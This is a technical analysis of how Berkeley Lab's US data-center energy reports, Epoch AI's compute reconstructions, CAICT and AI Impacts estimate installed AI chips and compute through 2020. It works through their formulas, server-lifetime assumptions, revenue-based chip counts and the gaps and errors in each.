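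Berkeley Lab has covered the decade in three reports on US data centers. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimates electricity use from 2000 to 2014 and projects it to 2020. Shehabi and colleagues updated the study in 2024 at the request of Congress, and Smith and colleagues updated it again in June 2026.

### From shipments to electricity

The model starts with IDC's figures for servers shipped to the US each year. For AI servers, the researchers divide the GPUs shipped among servers with two, four or eight GPUs, mostly using shares from Omdia. The split greatly affects the server count, since 800,000 GPUs would fill 400,000 servers with two GPUs each but only 100,000 with eight.

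To turn shipments into an installed base, the researchers assume that every server runs for a fixed number of years and then retires:

$$B_t=B_{t-1}+S_t-S_{t-L}$$

where *B* is the number of servers installed at the end of year *t*, *S* is the number shipped in a year, and *L* is the lifetime in years. If shipments are constant at 100,000 a year, a lifetime of three years gives an installed base of 300,000, and a lifetime of five years gives 500,000. When the lifetime is 4.4 years, the model counts the last four years of shipments in full and 40 per cent of the year before.

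The table compares constant shipments with shipments that grow by 50 per cent a year and reach 100,000 in the latest year.

| Lifetime | Installed base, constant shipments | Installed base, growing shipments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 300,000 | 211,000 |
| 4.4 years | 440,000 | 249,000 |
| 5 years | 500,000 | 260,000 |

Assuming that servers last five years instead of three raises the estimated installed base by 67 per cent if shipments are constant, but by only 23 per cent if they are growing.

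The researchers then estimate the average power of each type of server. In the 2024 report, an AI server draws 70 per cent of its rated power while working and 20 per cent while idle, so its average power is

$$P=R\,\bigl(0.7u+0.2(1-u)\bigr)$$

where *R* is the rated power and *u* is the share of time that the server spends working. Shehabi and colleagues set *u* at 80 per cent for training and 40 per cent for inference. A server with eight A100s and a rated power of 6.5 kilowatts would average 3.9 kilowatts in training and 2.6 in inference.

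The model multiplies the average power per server by the number of servers and the 8,760 hours in a year to get the servers' electricity use. It then multiplies the result by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment, to account for cooling and power losses. A thousand of the A100 inference servers would use about 23 gigawatt-hours a year, or about 34 at a PUE of 1.5.

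These totals come from the model, not from electricity meters, so they cannot confirm the server counts used to calculate them. The power assumptions are also uncertain, because the 70 and 20 per cent figures are based on measurements of H100 servers and may not fit the V100 servers of the late 2010s.

Smith and colleagues lowered their assumption about the share of time that inference servers spend working after industry experts told them that operators buy enough servers for peak demand, which leaves many idle at other times. They now use the rate for ordinary company servers, which was about 15 per cent in 2020. At that rate, the A100 server would average 1.8 kilowatts instead of 2.6. An analyst estimating the number of servers from a given amount of electricity would get a figure 45 per cent higher than under the old assumption.

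### How the three reports differ

| | 2016 report | 2024 report | June 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last historical year | 2014 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Accelerators | no separate category | GPUs | GPUs and custom chips |
| Lifetime of accelerated servers | none given | 4.4 years through 2019, 5 in 2020 | 5 years |
| US data-center electricity in 2014 | 70 TWh | about 60 TWh | none given |
| US data-center electricity late in the decade | 73 TWh projected for 2020 | 76 TWh in 2018 | slightly lower than in the 2024 report |

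The 2016 report sorts servers by price and has no category for accelerators. Its most expensive class, servers above $250,000, included many supercomputers. The researchers did not foresee the rise of AI, and the 2024 report's estimates of electricity use from 2018 to 2020 are higher than those in every scenario in the 2016 report.

The installed base also grew faster than the researchers had expected. In announcing its 2016 report, Berkeley Lab (2016) projected growth of 40 per cent from 2010 to 2020. Shehabi and colleagues later estimated growth of 50 per cent in six years, from 14 million servers in 2014 to 21 million at the end of 2020.

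Part of that growth comes from a longer assumed server lifetime, which rises from 4.4 years in 2019 to 5 years in 2020. This keeps another 60 per cent of the servers shipped in 2016 in the 2020 installed base. US shipments in 2016 were between 2.8 million and 3.4 million servers, so the change adds 1.7 million to 2.0 million servers, more than the 1.6 million AI servers in the 2020 total.

Berkeley Lab has also revised its estimates for past years. Its 2016 report put 24 per cent of US servers in hyperscale data centers in 2014, and its 2024 report lowered that share to 8 per cent. This matters for AI because the lab's model assigns GPU servers only to hyperscale and large colocation data centers (buildings where companies rent space for their own machines).

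The clearest error in the 2016 report is its overestimate of the power of high-end servers. The researchers extended the growth rate for 2000 to 2007, about 7 per cent a year, for 13 more years, which brought these servers to 20 kilowatts each in 2020. Shehabi and colleagues acknowledge that this was too high and now assume 10 kilowatts in every year, in line with the most powerful servers on the market.

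If power grew 7 per cent a year to reach 20 kilowatts in 2020, it was about 8.3 kilowatts in 2007. From that starting point, growth of only 1.4 per cent a year would have reached 10 kilowatts by 2020. Projecting AI chip figures from the 2020s back to 2010 carries the same risk, because a small error in the growth rate compounds over a similar number of years.

### AI servers up to 2020

Berkeley Lab's figures for accelerated servers begin in 2017, the first year of IDC's GPU data. The reports give only a few numbers in their text for the years up to 2020.

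| Date | US estimate | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 14 million servers, all conventional | 2024 |
| 2017 | GPU servers used less than 2 TWh | 2024 |
| 2018 | 16.3 million servers, almost all conventional | 2026 |
| End of 2020 | 21 million servers, including 1.6 million AI servers | 2024 |

The word "conventional" in the 2014 row comes from the model's categories; GPU machines such as Titan were already running that year. If the model counts only GPUs shipped from 2017 on, it omits older ones that were still running. Nvidia's data-center revenue from 2014 to 2016 was about $1,450 million, enough for roughly 370,000 GPUs worldwide at $3,900 each or 720,000 at $2,000. With a lifetime of 4.4 years, all of these would still have been in service at the end of 2017. IDC counted at most about 0.5 million GPUs shipped to the US in 2017, so the omission could be large. It would also make the installed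 base appear to grow faster than it did.

IDC's GPU figures support the description of the 2018 installed base as almost all conventional servers. At 0.5 million a year, about a million GPUs would have reached the US in 2017 and 2018. If each GPU server held at least two, they would have filled no more than 500,000 servers, or about 3 per cent of the 16.3 million installed servers. If each held four, the share would have been about 1.5 per cent.

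The 1.6 million AI servers at the end of 2020 include machines without accelerators, which have two CPUs and more memory and faster networking than an ordinary server. If GPU shipments in 2020 were close to those of the three previous years, the US had received about 2 million GPUs since the start of 2017. That is enough for 1 million servers with two GPUs each, or 500,000 with four. At least 600,000 of the AI servers would therefore have had no GPU, or 1.1 million if the others averaged four. Multiplying all 1.6 million by four would give 6.4 million GPUs, more than three times IDC's figure.

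Adding up the GPU shipments directly is a safer way to count chips. The total is an installed base of up to about 1.5 million data-center GPUs in the US at the end of 2019, plus any that remained from before 2017.

Data center electricity use is a poor guide to the number of AI chips in these years. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US data centers used about 60 TWh in 2016 and 76 TWh in 2018. If GPU servers used 4 TWh in 2018, twice the upper limit for 2017, they would account for about 6 of the 16 TWh of growth. This includes cooling and other overhead, based on the average PUE of 1.55 that Smith and colleagues give for 2018. Conventional servers and other equipment must have caused most of the rest.

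The reports show most other yearly values only in charts, which are too coarse for estimating the number of AI servers before 2020. The installed-base chart in the 2024 report goes up to nearly 37 million servers in 2028, and the one in the 2026 report goes up to about 49 million in 2030. A reader who can measure a bar to within 1 per cent of the highest value could still be off by about 370,000 servers on the older chart and 490,000 on the newer one. These errors are about as large as the highest plausible number of accelerated servers in 2018.

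The chart of server electricity in the 2024 report goes up to about 380 TWh, so misreading it by 1 per cent of that range gives an error of nearly 4 TWh, twice the upper limit for GPU servers in 2017. The charts are precise enough to show that AI servers were a small part of the total, but too coarse for yearly counts from 2017 to 2019.

### How long servers and GPUs lasted

Berkeley Lab uses a 4.4-year lifetime for all servers through 2019, which it inferred for its 2016 report by comparing IDC's installed base with IDC's shipments. The installed base in any year equalled the last four years of shipments plus about 40 per cent of shipments from the year before those. That share hardly changed between 2006 and 2020, even though the figures after 2014 were forecasts. This consistency suggests that IDC calculated its installed base with a fixed retirement rule. If so, the 4.4 years is IDC's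 assumption, not evidence of how long owners kept their servers.

The 2024 report applies the same lifetimes to AI servers as to other servers because the researchers had no data to separate them. Smith and colleagues assume five years for accelerated servers, which IDC and Omdia report as typical for servers in use today. They also test four years and 5.5 years because the evidence conflicts. Some industry experts report lifetimes of one to three years, while Google claims full use of eight-year-old TPUs, according to an October 2025 news report that Smith and colleagues cite. Chips of that age would date from 2017, the year of the TPU v2.

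The choice of a four, 4.4 or five-year lifetime matters mainly for older cards such as the K20X and K80. Under any of the three, all GPUs shipped in 2017 or later would still have been in service at the end of 2020.

The most detailed evidence on those older cards comes from Titan, where Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) recorded the service time of each GPU. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analyzed the 19,319 GPUs that ORNL first installed before 2016. Of these, 1,127 failed by losing their connection to the CPU and 3,093 through memory errors. The other 15,099, or 78 per cent, had no recorded failure of either kind. Lost connections were most common after about 3.5 years of service. Memory errors peaked at about the same age and again later.

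These failure rates may not apply to other GPUs, because Titan's cards had an unusual defect. According to ORNL's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, corrosion of a resistor on the boards began to cause failures in 2016. GPUs that ran hotter or did more work failed more often. Some cards also stayed in service after a failure. *SSH-Net* (2026), which uses the same data, notes that a GPU could fail several times and counts only the first failure.

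Min and colleagues report that more than 30,000 GPUs served in Titan's 18,688 GPU positions over its life. Since 19,319 of them arrived before 2016, ORNL must have installed at least about 10,700 from 2016 on. That is about two and a half times the 4,220 failures among the older cards, so ORNL probably replaced many GPUs before they failed. Using the TOP500 count of 18,688 to measure shipments to Titan would miss more than a third of them.

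In a presentation, Rogers (2013) gave Titan a production life of 60 months, through 2017. The lab did not shut it down until August 2019, according to ORNL's *A long-running supercomputer with tremendous impact*. If all 18,688 positions were full for seven years, the 30,000 GPUs served an average of about 4.4 years each. This average matches Berkeley Lab's figure by coincidence, and it would have been higher if the shutdown had not cut short the newer cards' service.

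Titan therefore ran for nearly seven years, but its GPUs lasted at most 4.4 years on average. A model with a five-year lifetime would drop the GPUs shipped in 2012 from the installed base in 2017, when many of them were probably still running. It would also count any replacement cards as additions to the installed base, even though each one filled an existing position.

### Gaps in the model

Berkeley Lab's reports cover only the US, and the installed base elsewhere could have grown at a different rate. Scaling the US figures up to a world total would require knowing the US share of AI chips, which the reports do not estimate.

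The reports also provide no independent check on IDC, because both the shipment figures and the 4.4-year lifetime come from its data. If IDC undercounted 2018 GPU shipments by half, Berkeley Lab's estimate of installed GPUs from that year would also be too low by half. *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report* (Shehabi, 2025) lists future GPU shipments and how operators run GPU servers among the main data gaps, but not past shipments.

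The 2024 report counts only GPUs as accelerators, so its figures for AI servers exclude Google's TPU machines. Smith and colleagues added custom chips, but the TPU servers in their power estimates use only the sixth and seventh generations. Their report is therefore of little help with TPU v1 to v4.

The model may count some GPUs that did other work as AI hardware, because it assigns every GPU in IDC's data to training, inference or both, with no category for scientific simulation. If IDC's figures include Summit's V100s, for example, the model treats them as part of AI servers.

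It also assumes that every server shipped during a year is running by the end of it. Some installed servers did no work. The 2016 report assumes that 10 per cent of servers in companies' own data centers were inactive, as were 5 per cent of those in the data centers of hyperscale and other service providers. There is no comparable estimate for GPU servers.

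## Epoch AI's reconstructions of the installed stock

Energy studies estimate how many servers and GPUs were running but do not convert those counts into computing power. The closest thing to a ready-made series of installed AI compute is an estimate Epoch AI published in 2025. It gives the combined peak speed of Nvidia's data-center chips by quarter and chip generation, excluding gaming cards and TPUs. The 2019 and 2020 values are usable with some corrections. The 2017 and 2018 values are based on so few machines that they are a poor guide to growth.

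### From known clusters to a world total

Epoch AI starts with its dataset of AI supercomputers, which records how many chips of each type entered known clusters and when. It calculates the spending on these chips by multiplying their numbers by estimated prices, which start at each chip's launch price and fall by 30 per cent a year. It then compares this spending with Nvidia's revenue, assuming that 80 per cent of Data Center revenue came from AI chips and that chips began running three months after their sale.

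Observed spending covers only about a fifth of the total, so Epoch AI scales it up. The unseen clusters are assumed to contain the same mix of chips as the known ones:

$$N_g=n_g\times\frac{0.8\,R}{\sum_h n_h\,p_h}$$

Here *n* is the number of chips of a given type that entered known clusters in a quarter, *p* is the price of that type, *R* is Nvidia's Data Center revenue three months earlier, and *N* is the estimated number of chips worldwide. Suppose known clusters gained 10,000 V100s at $9,000 each and 5,000 P100s at $6,000 each, a total of $120 million. If Nvidia's revenue was $750 million, the chips' share was $600 million, five times that amount. The estimated world totals would then be 50,000 V100s and 25,000 P100s.

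If the known clusters gained only one type of chip, their size does not affect the estimate, which is revenue divided by price. This was nearly the case in 2019, when V100s dominated the dataset, so the series for that year is close to the revenue method applied to a single product.

Epoch AI next multiplies each chip count by the chip's peak FP16 speed, using the tensor-core figure for chips that have tensor cores. It subtracts failed chips by assuming that lifetimes are normally distributed with a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The mean is a compromise between the lifetimes suggested by two sets of failure data, about 3 years for Titan and about 9 years for a cluster of H100s at Meta.

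The resulting stock grew by a factor of 2.3 a year from 2019 (90 per cent interval: 2.2 to 2.5) and reached 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s by the end of 2024 (interval: 3.6 to 4.7 × 10²¹).

### Values for 2017 to 2020

The table gives Epoch AI's values for the last quarter of each year, in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The P100 belongs to the Pascal generation, the V100 to Volta and the A100 to Ampere. The totals for 2019 and 2020 also include 0.14 from a workstation card, the Quadro RTX 5000.

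| Last quarter of | Pascal | Volta | Ampere | Total | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.5 | 1.3 | – | 2.8 | – |
| 2018 | 2.2 | 24 | – | 26 | 9.4 times |
| 2019 | 2.2 | 52 | – | 54 | 2.1 times |
| 2020 | 2.2 | 100 | 34 | 136 | 2.5 times |

Dividing these values by the speed of each generation's main card converts them into chip counts. The 2017 total is equivalent to about 71,000 P100s and 10,000 V100s. By the end of 2019 there were 104,000 P100s and 416,000 V100s, and by the end of 2020 there were another 384,000 V100s and 109,000 A100s.

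The 2019 figures can be checked against prices. The series adds 224,000 V100s that year, all in the last three quarters. Three-quarters of Nvidia's fiscal 2020 revenue, at an 80 per cent share, is $1,790 million, or about $8,000 per V100. This is close to the $7,200 to $9,000 implied by a March 2019 Nvidia slide, so the additions in those three quarters are reasonable if V100s made up nearly all sales.

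The same check fails for 2017. Eighty per cent of fiscal 2018 revenue is $1,544 million, or about $19,000 for each of the 81,000 chips. Allowing for the three-month lag would lower this somewhat, because revenue was rising, but not to a believable price. Much of the year's revenue seems not to have been converted into chip counts in the series.

### Faults in the early years

Before 2017, the only chip listed in Epoch AI's table is the K20, at zero throughout. Two features of the method could cause this. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue only from 2015, so it has no revenue data for scaling up clusters from 2012 or 2013. It also measures speed at FP16, and no Nvidia GPU had FP16 hardware before 2016.

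A rough calculation shows how much is missing. The 450,000 Teslas that Nvidia had shipped by March 2015 would have had a combined FP32 peak of 0.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if all were M2090s, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if all were K20Xs. At average 2022 prices, Nvidia's revenue implies another 254,000 to 300,000 GPUs in 2015 and 2016. If each was as fast as one of the two GPUs on a K80, they would add 1.1 to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

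The missing stock therefore comes to about 1.7 to 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s before retirements, which is about as large as the 2017 total. Adding it to the 2017 and 2018 totals would cut growth in 2018 from more than ninefold to five- or sixfold. It would raise the 2020 total by at most about 2 per cent.

Volta chips have the opposite problem of appearing too early. The series has 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s of them in the first quarter of 2017, but Nvidia did not announce the V100 until that May. A likely cause is that a cluster's starting date was known only to the year and was entered as January. No other chip has an entry above zero that quarter, so the method would have assigned all of the revenue to Volta. If those 10,400 V100s had been P100s, the stock at the start of 2017 would have been a sixth as large.

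The estimated stock does not grow in the third quarter of 2017 or the first quarter of 2019. Nvidia's sales fell around the second of these quarters but did not stop, so the more likely explanation is that no known cluster opened in either quarter. Observed spending would then be zero, leaving nothing to scale up, and the quarter's revenue would be missing from the estimate. At $8,000 per V100, an average quarter of fiscal 2020 would have added about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 17 per cent of the total for the end of 2019.

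Pascal's total also looks too low. The P100 went on sale in 2016, but the generation first appears in the second quarter of 2017 and stops growing in the third quarter of 2018, at the equivalent of 104,000 P100s. If half of Nvidia's Data Center revenue in fiscal 2017 and 2018 had come from P100s at $9,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 153,000 of them, and more if the price were lower.

The Pascal total then stays at exactly 2.2 × 10¹⁸ until the end of 2024, although roughly nine-tenths of those chips should have failed by then under the stated lifetimes. The published table apparently doesn't subtract failed chips, at least for Pascal. This matters little for the 2010s, since only about 9 per cent of chips would fail within three years.

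Cheap inference cards are a larger omission. The series leaves out Nvidia's T4, although Nvidia reported record T4 shipments in early 2020. Companies could spread T4s across many ordinary servers without building a cluster large enough to be included in Epoch AI's dataset.

Leaving out T4s lowers the compute estimate as well as the chip count. Nvidia rated the T4 at 65 TFLOPS at FP16, about half the V100's speed, and it sold for less than a third of the price. If 80 per cent of fiscal 2020 revenue had come from V100s at $9,000 each, customers would have gained 265,000 chips and 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If that same revenue had come equally from V100s and T4s, they would have gained 566,000 chips and 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about a third more rated compute.

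### The chip share and the falling prices

Epoch AI puts the share at 80 per cent because Nvidia also sells networking equipment, and thinks the true share stayed between 70 and 90 per cent throughout. It dates the Mellanox purchase to 2019, when the deal was agreed, but Nvidia did not own the company until April 2020, so networking sales can't explain the other 20 per cent of revenue before then.

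Other products may explain it instead. The Next Platform estimated that Tesla made up about 62 per cent of Data Center revenue at the end of fiscal 2016 and 75 per cent a year later, and GRID the rest. By those estimates, 80 per cent is slightly too high. If GRID had become negligible by 2019, the true share could have been close to 100 per cent, and the series would understate that year's chips by a fifth.

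An error of this kind also affects the growth rate if it is confined to the early years. Raising the stock at the end of 2019 by 25%, while leaving 2024 unchanged, lowers average growth over the five years from 2.35 to 2.25 times a year. However, the quarter with no additions and the missing T4s affect the installed total in 2019 about as much as this error does.

The assumption that prices fell has weaker support in this period. Epoch AI based the 30 per cent decline on anecdotal reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price after two years. The Register put the V100 at more than $9,000 in 2018, and Nvidia's slide still implied about $9,000 in March 2019. At Epoch AI's rate, the price would have fallen to about $6,300 within a year.

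When one chip dominates sales, an error in its price directly affects the estimated number of chips. A two-year-old chip keeps 49 per cent of its launch price if prices fall 30 per cent a year, and 81 per cent if they fall 10 per cent. For the same revenue, the slower decline would give an estimate of 40 per cent fewer chips.

### Why the interval is too narrow

To calculate its 90 per cent interval, Epoch AI drew 500 random samples from its list of clusters, recalculated the series for each and measured the spread of the growth rates. This technique, called bootstrapping, shows how much the result depends on which clusters happen to be in the list, but it can't correct a fault that all the samples share.

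If the list has no T4s, no sample can contain one. Nor can any sample supply the revenue for 2013. Every sample also uses the same 80 per cent share and the same price decline. Some samples may leave out the misdated Volta cluster, but they do not replace it with the right chips.

The interval is narrow partly because Nvidia's revenue sets the same total spending in every sample. Choosing different clusters changes only how the method divides that spending among chips. Almost all the known chips in 2019 were V100s, so nearly every sample would give the same division, and the estimate would appear more precise than it is because the list of clusters has so little variety.

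Epoch AI tested some of its assumptions separately. The totals below are for about the start of 2025.

| Change to the method | Growth per year | Total (10²¹ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 times | 3.9 |
| Prices fall by 10 to 40 per cent a year | 2.3 to 2.4 times | 3 to 5 |
| Lag of 1 or 6 months | 2.3 to 2.4 times | 3 to 5 |
| Largest cluster in each quarter removed | 2.4 times | 4 |
| Mean lifetime of 3 or 9 years | 2.3 times | 3 or 4 |
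| Data grouped by year instead of quarter | 2.1 times | 4 |

Grouping the data by year gives a growth rate outside the 90 per cent interval. This is consistent with the problem of empty quarters, because yearly grouping would include the revenue lost in those quarters. That would raise the early stock but hardly change the later total, so growth would be slower. The tests of prices and lags also produce totals outside the interval of 3.6 to 4.7 × 10²¹.

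The effects of these tests on the 2019 and 2020 totals are not reported. Recent chips make up most of the 2025 total, so it can stay almost the same while the total for an early year changes greatly. The evidence on prices, empty quarters and T4s suggests that the 2019 and 2020 values could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, and the 2017 value by more.

### Why AI Chip Sales begins in 2022

Epoch AI's second reconstruction, *AI Chip Sales*, appeared on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among products using what executives told investors, then divides each product's revenue by a range of reported prices. The reconstruction does not rely on the mix of chips in known clusters.

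In principle, this method is also better for the 2010s, because a quarter with no clusters listed would not distort the estimate. But Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia begin in 2022, mainly because, it says, more information is available for recent years. It adds that the latest two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

The second argument is sound for anyone who wants to know today's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The older series put installed capacity at the end of 2021 at 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which equals about 330,000 H100s at FP16, or 2 per cent of the newer total. Leaving out the 2010s therefore barely changes the total, but it makes the dataset useless as a record of those years.

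Extending the estimates backwards would also require evidence that may not exist. Nvidia did not separate computing from networking revenue even for 2022, so Epoch AI assumed that computing made up 75 per cent of the combined figure. That problem nearly disappears before April 2020, but the main difficulty then is the split between V100s and T4s, because executives gave growth rates and records for the two cards rather than revenue.

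Epoch AI has said that it may add earlier years. The dataset's change log, which runs to March 2026, lists no such extension. A January 2026 revision instead removed the TPU v3, a chip from 2018, from the estimates for 2022.

### How far the estimates missed disclosed totals

Readers can check *AI Chip Sales* against totals that Nvidia and Amazon later disclosed for some chips, which isn't possible for the pre-2021 years of the 2025 series. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive gave figures, excluding China, for the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and its successor, Blackwell.

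| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate | Disclosed total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, first estimate | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

The Blackwell comparison depends on what counts as a GPU. Nvidia's slide showed 6 million, but Epoch AI halved this because each package contains two silicon dies that Nvidia counted separately. A note on the slide explained this count, but no similar explanation exists for the 450,000 Teslas announced in 2015.

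The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it seems because Epoch AI used Nvidia's disclosed total to adjust its model as well as to test it. According to the change log, Epoch AI found an error in its code that had set prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. Correcting the error raised the estimated number of Hopper chips above Nvidia's total, so Epoch AI increased its price assumptions, which brought the estimate almost back to where it had been.

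Without reported revenue, estimates can be much further off, as Epoch AI's was for Trainium2. In the notes to its January table, Epoch AI had said it was "relatively confident" that shipments exceeded 2 million.

The errors for Hopper and Blackwell are the more relevant comparison for Nvidia's chips in the late 2010s, because estimates for those chips would also start from reported revenue. These errors are probably a best case, because Epoch AI had detailed comments from executives on the product mix and many reported prices for 2023 to 2025, and much less of either exists for 2017 to 2020.

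The two reconstructions differ substantially for 2022. The older series adds 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s of Ampere chips that year, equivalent to 1.67 million A100s. The newer dataset has about 730,000 A100s and A800s (a version of the A100 for China) from the end of January to December, according to Epoch AI's table. The older figure is 2.3 times as high, and January's missing sales could explain only a little of the difference.

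Falling prices probably explain most of the gap. Dividing 80 per cent of Nvidia's $15 billion in Data Center revenue for that fiscal year by 1.67 million chips gives about $7,200 per chip. The newer dataset uses a price of $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100 in 2022.

The two datasets agree much better on the newer Hopper chips. The older series implies that about 3 million were in operation at the end of 2024. The newer dataset lists 3.7 million H100s, H200s and H800s delivered by then. Assuming a three-month lag between delivery and operation, 3.0 million of those would have been running. So the older method may work well for a chip near its launch and overcount it later. The older series added 384,000 V100s in 2020, when the chip was already two to three years old, so that year's figure deserves more caution than 2019's.

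### Other reconstructions that reach before 2020

The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, separately estimated the world's AI compute in 2020 at 107 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. CAICT took accelerator shipments from IDC and Gartner and multiplied each year's number by the average speed of that year's chips. It then added up the latest six years, so every chip counts in full for six years and then not at all.

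CAICT's total includes reconfigurable chips and ASICs as well as GPUs, unlike Epoch AI's series. CAICT states it "converted to FP32" but does not give the conversion rate, which greatly affects how the two compare. The Nvidia chips that Epoch AI counts for the end of 2020 have a combined FP32 peak of about 16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s without tensor cores, a seventh of CAICT's total. If CAICT halved FP16 speeds, its total corresponds to 214 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at FP16, about 1.6 times Epoch AI's.

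Halving is the more plausible reading. CAICT estimates that China had 56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2020. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) reports that China shipped 500,000 AI servers in six years, apparently to the end of 2021. Dividing the 2020 figure by all 500,000 gives 112 TFLOPS per server. That would take seven V100s per server at ordinary FP32 speed, but fewer than two at half their tensor speed.

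CAICT's figures also allow a rough estimate for 2016, which is missing from Epoch AI's series. CAICT reports that ordinary servers in China grew from 23 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2015 to 77 × 10¹⁸ in 2020. If they grew steadily, they would have reached about 29 × 10¹⁸ in 2016. That year they made up 95 per cent of the country's computing power, and AI chips made up 3 per cent. China's AI compute would then have been about 0.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2016 and would have grown about 2.8-fold a year to 2020. CAICT's rounding of the 3 per cent share could alone put the 2016 value off by a sixth.

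CAICT's division between countries is harder to believe. It gives China 52 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2020 and the United States 19 per cent, which is about 20 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. About 330,000 TPU v3s, counted at half their 16-bit speed, would supply the whole American share, and Google used enough electricity to have run two to three times as many. CAICT may have left out most TPUs, since Google did not sell them, or assigned too many shipments to China.

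AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has made two wider estimates. *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) gives a total of 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹. It multiplies the yearly value of the GPU market by the computing speed a dollar bought, then removes old chips, assuming a mean lifetime of six years. The total is about four times Epoch AI's estimate of the Nvidia stock for the same quarter, mainly because it covers all kinds of GPUs, apparently even those built into Apple's devices.

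The calculation goes back to 2010, but AI Impacts had market figures only from 2017. For the years before then, its best guess assumes slow growth, its lower bound assumes exponential growth, and its upper bound assumes no growth. Results from running the model for 2012 or 2015 would therefore mostly reflect those assumptions.

The AI Impacts figure for TPUs is probably too low as well. AI Impacts estimated 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s by assuming that seven Google data centers had equal numbers of TPUs. Epoch AI's later dataset includes about 185,000 TPU v4s delivered between the end of October 2022 and March 2023, which alone had a peak of 5.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

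The earlier estimate, by AI Impacts (2016), covers all computing hardware at the end of 2015, including PCs and phones. It divides yearly hardware spending of $300 billion to $1,500 billion by a price of $3 per billion FLOP/s and assumes that hardware lasts three years. After adjustments, the result is 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. AI Impacts has since marked the page as out of date.

Even the lower end is more than 100 times the 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that 450,000 K20Xs would have provided. The estimate also assumes that buyers mostly bought the cheapest computing power, which at the time came from GPUs. It is a loose upper bound on the hardware that could have run AI in 2015, and it can't be used to separate AI chips from the rest.

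## Where the sources agree and where they clash

No source has a chip count for every year from 2010 to 2020. In the table, C means a direct count, E an estimate, L a lower bound, and a dash no figure. A 0 means the source lists no compute for that year, even though chips were running. The table includes only figures that are free to read.

| Source | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
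|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's announced Tesla total | – | – | – | – | – | C | – | – | – | – | – |
| Nvidia's data-center revenue | – | – | – | E | E | E | E | E | E | E | E |
| Google's statements on TPUs | – | – | – | – | – | L | L | L | L | L | L |
| Rakers's model | – | – | – | – | – | E | E | E | E | E | E |
| Deloitte | – | – | – | – | – | – | E | – | – | – | – |
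| IDC, GPUs shipped to the US | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | E | E | E | – |
| Omdia, revenue | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | E | E |
| Customs and factory data | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| TOP500 machines | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L |
| Berkeley Lab, AI servers in the US | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | E | E | E | E |
| Epoch AI, installed compute | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | E | E | E | E |
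| CAICT, installed compute | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | E |

The only direct count is Nvidia's announcement of March 2015, which gives a running total, not one year's shipments. The only sources for 2010 to 2012 are lists of supercomputers. The table has no row for gaming cards because no source reports how many were used for AI.

The 2019 column has six estimates, but several rely on the same data. Berkeley Lab takes its GPU shipments from IDC, and Epoch AI scales its figures to Nvidia's revenue. When estimates share data, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, so where possible the checks below compare sources that use different data.

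### Early 2015: 450,000 GPUs or none

HPCwire reported that Nvidia had shipped 450,000 Tesla GPUs by March 2015, but Epoch AI's series shows no compute until 2017. The series' zeros from late 2012 on must be wrong, because the Titan supercomputer came online then, and its 18,688 GPUs alone had an FP32 peak of 7.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

The missing amount is 0.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if all 450,000 GPUs were M2090s and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ if all were K20Xs. Nvidia sold both, so the true amount must lie between these figures. Because the K20X appeared in November 2012, the table uses its speed for every GPU shipped in fiscal 2014 and 2015 and the M2090's speed for all earlier ones. The rows use three assumptions about when the GPUs shipped.

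| Assumption about timing | Shipped in fiscal 2014 and 2015 | Shipped earlier | FP32 peak (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments grew 62% a year | 284,000 | 166,000 | 1.3 |
| Average revenue of $2,000 per GPU | 231,000 | 219,000 | 1.2 |
| Average revenue of $4,000 per GPU | 115,500 | 334,500 | 0.9 |

The last row is the least likely, because shipments would have had to fall while the business grew. The best estimate is therefore 1.2 to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

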